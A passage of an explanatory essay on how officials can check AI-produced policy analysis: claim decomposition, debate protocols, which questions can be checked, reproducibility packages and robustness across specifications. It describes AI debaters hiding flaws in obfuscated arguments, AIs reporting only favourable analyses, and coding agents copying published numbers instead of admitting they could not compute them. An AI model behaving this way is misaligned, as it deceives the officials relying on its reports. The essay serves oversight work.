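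How finely to split also matters. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to split text to suit the checker. The model finds the checkable content, makes it stand alone, identifies relations such as cause and comparison, and then writes the sub-claims. Training rewarded correct final verdicts and sub-claims that met a quality checklist. Across six test settings, the model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75%, compared with 65.51% for FActScore's method, and produced about 8 sub-claims per text, compared with 23. When the team rewarded only the format and the final verdicts, the model split less and did worse on unfamiliar material.

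Most of those texts were short. On long chatbot answers, which yielded about 31 sub-claims each, the trained model's balanced accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The checker was a small model, and a better one would probably do better, but a two-hundred-page report is much longer than those answers.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A checker who reached the right sub-claim could recognise the errors described so far. But an AI can also split a false claim so that nobody knows which sub-claim to check. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The debater defending the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

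Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a suitable number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X and that it has none between X and itself. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might recognize this trick, but they found subtler versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

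In the general method, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or relying on several false claims that sound reasonable.

In the city's report, the AI could support its 25% estimate with 40 claims that rule out other explanations, such as milder winters, fewer young drivers or a change in how police count injuries. A second AI that has learned from hundreds of road studies might be confident that 25% is too high without knowing which of the 40 claims is wrong. It could say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic could say the same about an honest report. If the judge checks one claim at random, that claim will always be sound in an honest report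 and almost always sound in a dishonest one.

Greater expertise may not help someone find the flaw in an argument. An expert's confidence often comes from long experience. The argument written out for a layperson is much longer and has a different structure, so the expert may not be able to locate the flaw by intuition. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

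### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

The later paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) relies on robustness and changes the critic's task. One AI, the prover, splits its answer into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding an error so well that even the prover cannot find it.

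The method gives up completeness, because the estimator can also defeat a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn its conclusion. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability under such changes, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees. After one AI splits its claim into sub-claims, a second AI, the critic, either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single errors or picks a sub-claim to examine further. Suppose the claim holds if most published papers on a question are correct and support it, and the first AI says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed as supporting it. A paper picked at random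 from the listed two-thirds then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being wrongly listed, and 11 independent picks find such a paper about 96% of the time. But if the first AI says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, it loses under the new rules, because a single wrong paper would change the result and the critic would have to check all 50.

Each supporting paper may need its own supporting argument. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, there are about 970,000 statements at the third level. If the chance of picking a false branch is 1 in 4 at each level, about 190 runs of the debate give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

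The proofs assume that the judge's verdict on the last small claim is correct, but the disagreements in *NewsBench* show that even experts can't always give a correct one. Practical tests have mostly used easier material. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measured only whether final answers were correct, and it warns that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

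The city's forecast holds only if the injury count, the causal estimate and the inference from other cities are all correct. Three claims are few enough for Li and colleagues' method, because if one is false, a critic who picks a claim at random has at least a 1 in 3 chance of choosing a false one. The 40 claims that rule out other explanations are harder to check this way. If only one of them is false, a random pick finds it 1 time in 40, which is almost as bad as the case of the 50 papers. If the AI supported the 25% estimate with several separate studies that don't all draw on the same data, one mistake would not overturn it.

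## Sorting public questions by whether an answer can be checked

A list of sub-claims helps the official only if she knows which ones she can test before she has to decide. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which presents a benchmark of scientific predictions, uses a simple filter for this. A statement passes if a third party could judge it true or false without guessing, so vague statements fail.

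Some claims pass this filter but still can't be checked yet. Everybody would recognise the use of a nuclear weapon in war, but nobody can check today whether it will happen before 2097. The official therefore also needs to ask whether two people who disagree about the claim could agree in advance on what would settle it. If not, they are probably arguing about values or the meaning of a word, and more data won't help. If they could, she needs to ask whether the evidence already exists, as it does for records and calculations, and if it doesn't, whether someone can produce it before the decision by waiting or running an experiment. For claims about cause and effect that nobody can test by experiment, she has to ask what the AI is comparing with what.

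A single sentence can raise several of these questions, as in "Brexit has held back the British economy, and leaving the EU was a mistake". The economy's growth since the 2016 referendum is on record. How much it would have grown if Britain had stayed in the EU is a hypothetical question. Whether leaving was a mistake also depends on how much someone values national control over laws and borders.

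The table starts with the questions that are easiest to check. The costs and delays are rough.

| Kind of question | Example | Available check | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | How many people died on Britain's roads last year? | Look it up | Minutes | None |
| Calculation | What would a 5% pay rise for nurses cost, with the same number of staff? | Redo the sum from payroll data | Hours | None |
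| Short-term outcome | Will UK inflation be below 3% a year from now? | Wait and compare | Almost nothing | A year |
| Effect that an experiment can test | Does a new malaria vaccine protect young children? | Randomised trial | Thousands of volunteers | Years |
| Effect known only from observation | Does light drinking prevent strokes? | Compare people whose drinking differs for unrelated reasons | Health records of hundreds of thousands of people | Years, unless the records exist |
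| Single historical counterfactual | How large would the British economy be if the country had stayed in the EU? | No direct check; compare with other countries, and compare firms with each other | A research project | Years, with no final answer |
| Outcome decades away | Do children who leave a poor neighbourhood earn more as adults? | Follow them into adulthood | Thousands of families | Decades |
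| Contested definition | Did child poverty fall in the UK in 2010–11? | Agree on a definition, then look it up | Minutes, after agreement | As long as the dispute lasts |
| Value judgement | Should a health service pay more to prolong the lives of dying patients? | None for the answer; work out what each answer implies | Hours | Waiting does not help |

Even a recorded fact depends on other people's work. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that accurate public information needs an enormous "machinery of record" and a legal system to settle disputes about it. The official can look up road deaths in minutes because the state has already paid to count them. Where nobody has done this work, checking an answer can take as much effort as producing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an AI that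 finds one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To check any answer, a person has to open the file and find the number herself.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Some experiments are possible in principle but impractical to run. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose close to the yearly limit for the public raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 8 billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. If that chance is one in 10 million per reactor per year, running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years would produce one accident on average.

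In other cases researchers have plenty of data, but people have sorted themselves into the groups being compared. Light drinkers have fewer strokes than non-drinkers, but some non-drinkers stopped drinking because they were already ill. A natural experiment, in which something other than people's own choices decides who gets the treatment, can help. Many people in East Asia carry a gene variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so inheritance partly decides how much they drink. Iona Millwood and colleagues (2019) used this in a *Lancet* study of about 500,000 adults in China. A conventional comparison showed the usual benefit of moderate drinking. When they compared people by their genes, the risk of stroke rose steadily with alcohol and the benefit disappeared.

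This works only if the gene affects strokes through drinking alone. The researchers could test that assumption because few of the women in the study drank. If the variant affected strokes directly, it should have changed the women's risk too, and the researchers found no sign that it did. Few public questions allow a second test like this.

### No second history to compare

The United Kingdom left the EU only once, so Brexit doesn't allow the many comparisons that a gene varying among half a million people does. In *Brexit's slow-burn hit to the UK economy*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues estimate that by 2025 output per person was 6 to 8% lower than it would have been without Brexit. Part of their evidence compares the UK with 33 other advanced economies, averaged in five ways. One of these, synthetic control, uses the mix of countries whose economies most closely tracked the UK's before the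 referendum. According to Reuters' *How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, that mix was 61% United States, 11% Estonia, 10% Greece and 7% Italy, with smaller shares for other countries.

The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, objects that the estimated 8% loss results from the choice of comparison countries. The UK economy has grown by about 12% since 2016. If it had grown by another 8%, it would have outgrown every G7 country except the United States, which had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. Jessop considers France and Germany more natural comparisons, and comparing the UK with them shows no sign of an 8% loss. The growth figures are public and both sides can check each other's calculations, but there is no record of how the UK would have grown without Brexit, so the dispute is over which countries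 best indicate it.

Bloom and colleagues have two good answers. First, their five averages gave similar results, including the one that gives the most weight to large economies close to the UK. Second, they compared firms within the UK and found that those with closer ties to the EU grew faster than others before the referendum and more slowly afterwards. From this comparison, which doesn't use American growth, they estimate that business investment was about 12% lower by 2023/24. The method assumes that firms with few EU ties were unaffected, although they may have lost customers or found it easier to hire. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank that has published similar estimates, holds that people can debate the size of the effects but not the direction, which is reasonable given the evidence from firms. A ministry that needed to know whether the loss was 2% or 8% still couldn't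 find out for certain.

Scoring old forecasts can't settle the matter either. In 2016 economists expected Brexit to reduce UK GDP by 4% on average in the long run, with most of the loss coming within five years. Bloom and colleagues consider this roughly right because they find a loss of 4 to 6% by 2021. But that loss is itself an estimate based on comparing the UK with other countries, so anyone who rejects the comparison will reject the score too.

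Official bodies sometimes state such estimates with great confidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* concluded that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* traces the figure to modelling at Imperial College London. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already rebuilt a model by Imperial's Covid team that produced similar estimates. The original model let the trend in transmission change at only 12 points, set at the dates of government announcements and measures. When Wood and Wit let it change at any time and revised some assumptions about how the illness progresses, infections seemed to have been falling for some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating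 how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on a different date. They did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect, and their work does not give a correct figure to replace the 23,000.

### Answers that arrive too late

The results of even a nearly perfect experiment can arrive after the decision has been made. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment held a lottery among about 4,600 families in five cities, and some won vouchers to move out of housing projects in very poor areas. Early studies found that moving improved adults' physical and mental health but did not raise the earnings of adults or older children. Some people concluded that neighbourhoods matter little for economic success, according to Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard.

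When the first results came out, the families' youngest children were too young to have careers. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, later looked up their tax records and found that those who had moved before the age of 13 were earning more than those who stayed and were more likely to have gone to college. Brookings' *Sociology's revenge* puts the earnings gain at roughly $3,500 a year, or 31%, by their mid-twenties. Children who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than those who stayed. An official who relied on the first results would have had sound evidence, but not about the youngest children's adult earnings, which could not yet be measured.

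Intermediate outcomes can shorten the wait for an answer. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term results, such as early employment and earnings, to predict a long-term one. They tried this on nine years of data from a job-training experiment in California. The first year and a half of data was enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, and the estimate was more precise than one based on the later data. The method assumes that all of the programme's long-term effects already show in the short-term results.

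That is often not quite true. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the approach on nine long trials in developing countries and found that it underestimated benefits by 0.05 standard deviations on average. For incomes with a standard deviation of $20,000, this would be an error of $1,000. The study suggests that missing intermediate outcomes are part of the reason. In the housing experiment, a researcher would have needed an early sign of how a better neighbourhood affects a six-year-old, and the parents' earnings did not provide one.

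Even decades are too short to check the answers to some questions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 by small groups of experts and other well-informed people. Some of the forecasts covered 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted better than non-specialists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but specialists in border conflicts had no such advantage in predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell on both subjects as the forecasts extended further into the future, about two and a half times as fast for borders. A good record on one long-range subject is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another.

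The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. The answer will be known by 2097, but it may not show much about who judged the risk well. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of no use in a century is 36.6%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 90%. A century without such use would therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 2.5 to 1.

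### Terms whose meaning is the dispute

The official UK measure of relative poverty counts people whose household income is below 60% of the national median. In 2010–11 the median fell by about 3% after inflation, and some 300,000 children moved above the poverty line, mostly because the line had fallen. Ministers argued that the measure was misleading, and in 2016 Parliament abolished the legal targets based on it. The measure's defenders reply that being poor means being unable to take part in the ordinary life of one's society, and that this depends on what other people have. The main alternative is a line fixed in one year and raised only with prices, which can miss people who fall far behind everyone else.

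If an AI reports that child poverty fell in a given year, an official can confirm the number in minutes and still not know whether to accept the claim. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a better checker would not help. A checker can handle a question with several acceptable answers, but no fixed rule for accepting answers can always be right when the question's wording does not determine which answers are acceptable.

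Adding a definition of poverty makes the claim that poverty fell checkable, but people can then dispute the definition. The official can at least ask the AI for the result under each definition that people seriously defend. If all of them show a fall, she can accept that poverty fell without deciding how to define it. If only some do, the AI's answer depends on a choice of definition that it should not make for her.

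### Disagreement that survives the facts

NICE, the body that judges whether new treatments are good value for the health service in England, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health. From 2009 to 2022, NICE normally accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, but it accepted up to about £50,000 for drugs that prolonged the lives of people expected to die within two years.

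Suppose everyone agrees on what the drugs do and cost. At the upper limits, £3 million buys 60 healthy years for dying patients or 100 for other patients. One person thinks a year of life counts the same whoever gets it, and would spend the money on the other patients. Another thinks extra months matter more to someone who has very few left. No further observation would show either of them wrong.

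An AI can still work out what each position implies, and the official can check the arithmetic. Supporters of the higher limit have to accept that other patients lose 100 healthy years so that dying patients can gain 60, which means valuing a dying patient's year at least one and two-thirds times as much as anyone else's. Opponents have to accept that some dying patients will go without a drug that works. People sometimes change their minds when they see such figures or realize they took the opposite view on a similar question. But they may still disagree, and the AI could steer them by choosing which implications to show.

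### Rittel and Webber on problems without a final test

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought that difficulties like these affect nearly all public policy. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called planning problems "wicked" and listed ten properties that set them apart from problems in mathematics or chess. A mathematician knows when she has solved an equation, but a planner working on poverty has no such stopping rule and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Planners also have no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because a policy keeps having consequences, and late harm may outweigh early benefits. They can't learn by trial and error either, since nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then undo its effects.

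Moving to Opportunity supports the point that policies have no ultimate test, because the conclusions changed once the children grew up and could change again when the children are 60. Even so, an answer can be checked for the period that matters to a decision. A vaccine trial can't exclude every effect that might appear in 40 years, but doctors can find out whether the vaccine prevents malaria for the next two years. Moving to Opportunity also counts against the claim that planners cannot learn by trial, because the government tried a housing policy on a few thousand families without committing the whole country to it.

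Later writers have criticized the concept of wicked problems. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'*, reject it altogether and argue that policy researchers already had better ways to describe public problems. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* reports a survey in which policy experts saw few problems, if any, as having all the wicked attributes, but it still considers individual attributes useful for understanding a problem. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* attributes the concept to an outdated pessimism about social science, but grants that templates and simple rules rarely solve complex problems.

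Rittel and Webber's argument holds best for whole problems, such as what to do about poverty. An evaluator mostly deals with single claims, and a wicked problem contains many that are easy to check. Calling the whole problem wicked could excuse a careless AI from supplying evidence for the claims that can be checked.

The official should also record why a claim cannot be checked. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva* about Weinberg's article of the same name, called for distinguishing questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. In 2008 nobody could check how moving had affected the youngest children's earnings, but this became possible a few years later. If the official noted the reason, the ministry would know which decisions to reopen and when.

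### Does this favour whatever is easy to measure?

A ministry that demands checkable answers may end up caring mostly about what it can check. Something similar happened in the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government set strict targets for waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an eye hospital in Bristol that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. An estimated 25 patients lost vision as a result. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and about a third of the services "corrected" their recorded times to meet the target.

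Other evidence on the same policy is much more favourable. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared England with Scotland and found that the targets shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or worsening patients' health. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) studied the rule that emergency departments must deal with patients within four hours. The rule distorted some medical decisions, and hospitals admitted more patients, but it cut waits for the affected patients by 19 minutes and their deaths by about 14%.

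The targets seem to have worked where cutting the measured wait largely gave patients the quick treatment they needed. They did harm in Bristol because the neglected patients were in a queue that nobody measured. Doctors there still found the harm by looking for it, and they counted it. Anyone arguing against measurement in general would have to explain the lives that the four-hour rule saved.

AI could strengthen the pull toward questions whose answers can be checked. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden warns that people may get full use of an AI's abilities for goals that are easy to measure but much less for other goals, because developers cannot give the AI good feedback on them. For example, people usually get quick feedback when they build a new technology, but not when they try to work out whether releasing it would cause a catastrophe. If ministries also reward reports for passing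 checks, suppliers will have a reason to replace the question asked with a similar one that has a numerical answer.

Without the demand for checks, officials would accept or reject the AI's answers to the other questions based on how persuasive they were, so dropping it would not protect those questions. A better safeguard is to keep every claim on the official's list, including those marked as having no check, and to require the AI to explain how the conclusion depends on them. Some bias would remain, since a minister may still be more impressed by a column of figures than by a note that something important is unknown. In the housing experiment, the adults' earnings were available first. A list that also contained "effect on the youngest children: not known until they are adults" would have made it harder to conclude that neighbourhoods matter little.

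## Re-running the AI's data analysis

Several items on an official's list will depend on calculations, which she can have an analyst repeat. The forecast in the city's speed-limit report depended on the claim that lower limits had cut injuries by 25% on the affected streets of similar cities. Suppose the AI calculated this figure itself from the police records of 40 cities. An analyst can repeat the calculation only if the AI hands over everything it used.

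### What the package must contain

| Item | In this case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data and their source | The police files as downloaded, with the date, the web address and a fingerprint of each file | The AI may have altered or invented the data |
| Code | Every script between the raw files and the 25%, and the order in which to run them | The analyst has to guess how the AI cleaned the data |
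| Software environment | The name and version of every program and add-on | The code may crash or give a different number |
| Random seeds | The starting numbers for any step that uses chance | Two correct runs can disagree |
| Instructions to the AI | The full text of the request and of any later messages | Nobody can tell whether someone asked for a particular answer |
| Log of analyses | Everything the AI ran, including what it dropped | The best of 100 attempts looks like the only one |

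The fingerprint is a hash of the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters a single digit.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, comes with a package that has several of these features. It includes the unchanged input data, a list of the required software and one script that rebuilds the results. The paper gives the hash of the input and discloses that ChatGPT and Codex helped with the code and the interpretation. The script can also calculate the 8,500 points of the main regression a second way, patient by patient. The two versions differ by less than 10<sup>−14</sup>, so a coding error is unlikely unless both versions share it.

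Human researchers rarely write down every analysis they try, but the software an AI agent works in can record everything the agent runs with almost no effort. The log should come from that software, because an AI that picked a flattering result could also leave the others out of its own account.

### Going through the re-run

The analyst first downloads the records herself from the police and compares their hash with that of the AI's file. If the hashes differ, the police may have corrected some entries since, and she can ask them for the older version. If nobody can supply a file that matches, she has no evidence that the AI's data are real. The remaining steps would then show only that the AI's code agrees with the AI's file.

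Next she installs the software. Failures at this step are common and provide almost no evidence against the result. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of files written in R, a statistics language, ran on the first attempt. In another, over 90% of published notebooks, which combine code with text, did not list the outside software they needed.

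The analyst then runs the code. If it stops because a file is missing or a folder has a different name, someone has to repair it, and a repair can change the analysis without anyone noticing. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) describes an AI agent that fixed a crash by adding code to load the data, but got the file name wrong. A file with that name existed, so the program ran without an error and led to a wrong conclusion. The analyst should list every change and check that none of them affects the data or the method.

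When the code finishes, the official compares its output with the report. A difference in the last decimal place is usually harmless. If she gets 18% instead of 25%, the AI may have changed the code after writing the report, omitted the random seed or never calculated the number. The mismatch alone does not show which, so she should not use the figure until she has an explanation. Such mismatches are not rare. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes an in-house review of 24 papers at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, in which the code for only four ran easily without error and 58% gave results that differed from the published ones.

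Even if the numbers match, she should do two more checks. First, someone may have typed the 25% directly into the script, so she can remove half the cities and run it again. If it still prints exactly the same figure, it is probably not calculating anything. Second, she has to compare the code with the report's description of it. If the code drops three of the 40 cities in that description, the number will still reproduce even though the description is false.

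When people did the research, the analyst can ask them about anything unclear. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that involves authors because they often know relevant details that their papers leave out. An AI's working session may be gone by the time the ministry has questions, so the package has to contain those details from the start.

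### How often published research passes

The best figures come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a SCORE study in which Olivia Miske and 127 co-authors examined 600 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for only 24% of them. Independent analysts tried to reproduce 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. These rates were 91% and 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources and recreate the analysis from the paper's description.

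This gap probably overstates how much the code itself helps. The second group of analysts also had to rebuild the data, and careful researchers may be more willing to share. *The reliability of replications* describes a fairer comparison, which randomly assigned teams to receive either the original study and its code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code confirmed the direction and statistical significance of 95.7% of results, and teams without it confirmed 89.3%. The difference was much larger for exact numbers. Teams with the code matched 76.9% of results to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% for teams without it. Without the code, an analyst can often confirm that injuries fell but not that they fell by 25%.

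Re-running an analysis requires the code as well as the data, and researchers often don't share their code. According to AlphaGalileo's *Improving reproducibility of social science research*, a team asked researchers for the code behind more than 1,000 articles based on the European Social Survey, and only 35% provided it.

A failed re-run does not prove a finding wrong. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* lists other causes, including poor documentation, differences between computers and mistakes by the person checking. A ministry that insisted on precise reproduction would have rejected 23% of the papers whose authors had shared everything, and some of those papers were presumably right. The ministry can be stricter with an AI, because the supplier can have the AI run its own package on a clean computer before delivery, which would expose most of these problems while they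 are still easy to fix.

### When another AI does the re-run

AI agents have made re-running a data analysis cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents assessed ten published papers for $28 to $96 each (median $56), taking two to five hours per paper. The price covered both reproducing the original analyses and trying alternatives. All ten papers passed the reproduction check.

Agents do best when the package of data and code is complete. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers whose code the team had already run successfully by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code got every tested result right for 78.0% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the difference came from practical obstacles, such as missing software and file paths that worked only on the author's computer. In *Scaling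 Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built a system for studies that use one common statistical method. It succeeded with 87% of 92 papers, including every paper whose data and code it could get.

Agents can also repair broken packages. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 damaged copies of five working studies, with faults ranging from wrong file paths to missing functions. Agents that could explore the files and run the code restored the original results in 69 to 96% of cases, depending on the test. Language models that received only the script, the error messages and sometimes the paper did so in 31 to 79%.

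Agents do worse when they have to write the code themselves. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of 34 machine-learning papers in the easiest category, which required only running existing code, and 4 of 33 in the hardest, which required writing it from scratch. Results also vary by field. The best agent in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) succeeded in 53% of cases. Agents failed partly because they struggled to judge whether the available outputs supported the claim.

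In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data from 48 social science papers and a description of the methods, but hid the code and the results. Depending on the agent, 75 to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. When the same agent repeated an analysis, its two estimates differed by more than the original study's usual margin of error in 25 to 32% of comparisons. Many failures came from vague papers. One paper did not say which code in its data meant Democrat, and one agent assumed 100 while another correctly assumed 200. Rewriting the code can expose errors that re-running it would repeat, but when the new result disagrees with the original, the analyst still has to find out which of the two is wrong.

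An agent can also appear to confirm a result that it never calculated. Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code and Codex recognised this every time when they had only the package. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code gave the right response in 63.3% of attempts and Codex in 90.0%. In the other attempts, they tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it. The team then asked agents with the paper to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Codex's score fell to 60.0%. Claude Code scored 70.0%, so access to the paper seems to have lowered its score whatever the instructions. These percentages are based on only ten tasks with three attempts each.

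The ministry can avoid most of this by giving the agent the package without the report and having ordinary software compare the numbers, as Kohler and colleagues did. It loses little by doing so, since Claude Code fully reproduced 80.4% of the studies with the paper, only slightly more than without it.

### Data that outsiders may not see

Police files contain names and addresses, so the police may refuse to release them. The analyst then can't re-run the AI's analysis herself, but someone with access to the files may be able to do it for her. In France, a certification agency called cascad re-runs researchers' code on confidential data and certifies whether the results match.

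Another solution is to send the code to the data. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a British platform for studying medical records, write their code using dummy records. The platform then runs it on the real ones and publishes the code and a log of what it ran. A ministry could make an AI work the same way. The police would keep their files, and the log would include the analyses that the AI dropped.

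If neither arrangement is possible, the police could release artificial records with the same layout as the real ones. The official could use these to check whether the code runs and does what the report describes, but not whether the answer is 25%. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method related to the interactive proofs described earlier. It can show that a particular program produced a particular number from a file with a particular hash, without revealing the file. For a large analysis, producing the proof can take far more computing than the analysis itself, and the official still has to rely on the police to confirm that the hash belongs to their real records.

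### What a matching number leaves open

Once the analyst has traced the data to the police and confirmed that the code calculates the 25% from them, the official can rule out an invented figure or an error in copying the result into the report. A mistake in the code is harder to rule out. If the script counts every injury in one city twice, it will do so on every run, so somebody has to read the code or write a second version.

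The data may be wrong in ways that no code reveals. If the police stopped recording minor injuries in the year the limits changed, the records will show a fall in injuries that never happened. The study design may also be wrong. Cities often change their limits after an unusually bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The calculation would count that fall as an effect of the new limit.

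Another part of SCORE suggests how many published findings have problems that re-running the original analysis would not reveal. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. The new result was statistically significant and showed the original pattern for 151 claims (55.1%). With each paper weighted equally, the rate was 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. A factor with a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one with a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1%.

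The other claims may still be true. Only 24 of them showed a significant effect in an opposing pattern, while 98 showed no significant effect. Tyner and colleagues point out that they tried to replicate only positive results, which tend to overstate the true effect. A new study can also differ from the old one in a way that matters. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. But small samples are not the main explanation, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

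Reproducing a result is also a poor guide to whether it will replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, a further SCORE analysis by Abatayo and 85 co-authors found that the programme's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. The official therefore cannot treat a successful re-run as a substitute for new data, such as records from cities that the AI did not use.

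A result can reproduce exactly and then shrink or vanish in new data, and one reason is that the AI may have selected it from several analyses. Suppose the lower limits had no effect and the AI tried 20 independent analyses, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one would show a significant effect is 64%. The AI could then report only that one, and it would reproduce exactly. The official could find the other 19 in a complete log. But an AI that knows what answer the ministry hopes for may get it in one attempt by picking a favourable method at the outset. The log would then contain nothing suspicious, and the analyst would have to run the other defensible analyses herself.

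## Testing whether other reasonable analyses give the same result

Suppose the AI's figure of a 25% fall in injuries passes every test so far, and a statistician who reads the method finds nothing wrong with it. The official still knows the result of only one analysis, when many others could reasonably answer her question. The AI had to decide whether to count crashes or injured people, whether to compare each city with the year before its new limit or the five years before, whether to leave out cities that installed speed cameras at the same time, and how much weight to give large cities. Seven such choices with three reasonable options each give 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, possible analyses, called specifications. If most of them show a fall of about 25%, the choices hardly matter. If most show a fall of 5%, the AI has reported an unusual result, either by chance or on purpose.

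### When many people analyse the same data

Researchers can measure how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same data and question. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a well-known 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a larger test published in 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

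Two studies published in *Nature* in April 2026 give a better idea of how common such disagreement is. Aczél, Szászi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse the data for each, using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions were more stable. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%.

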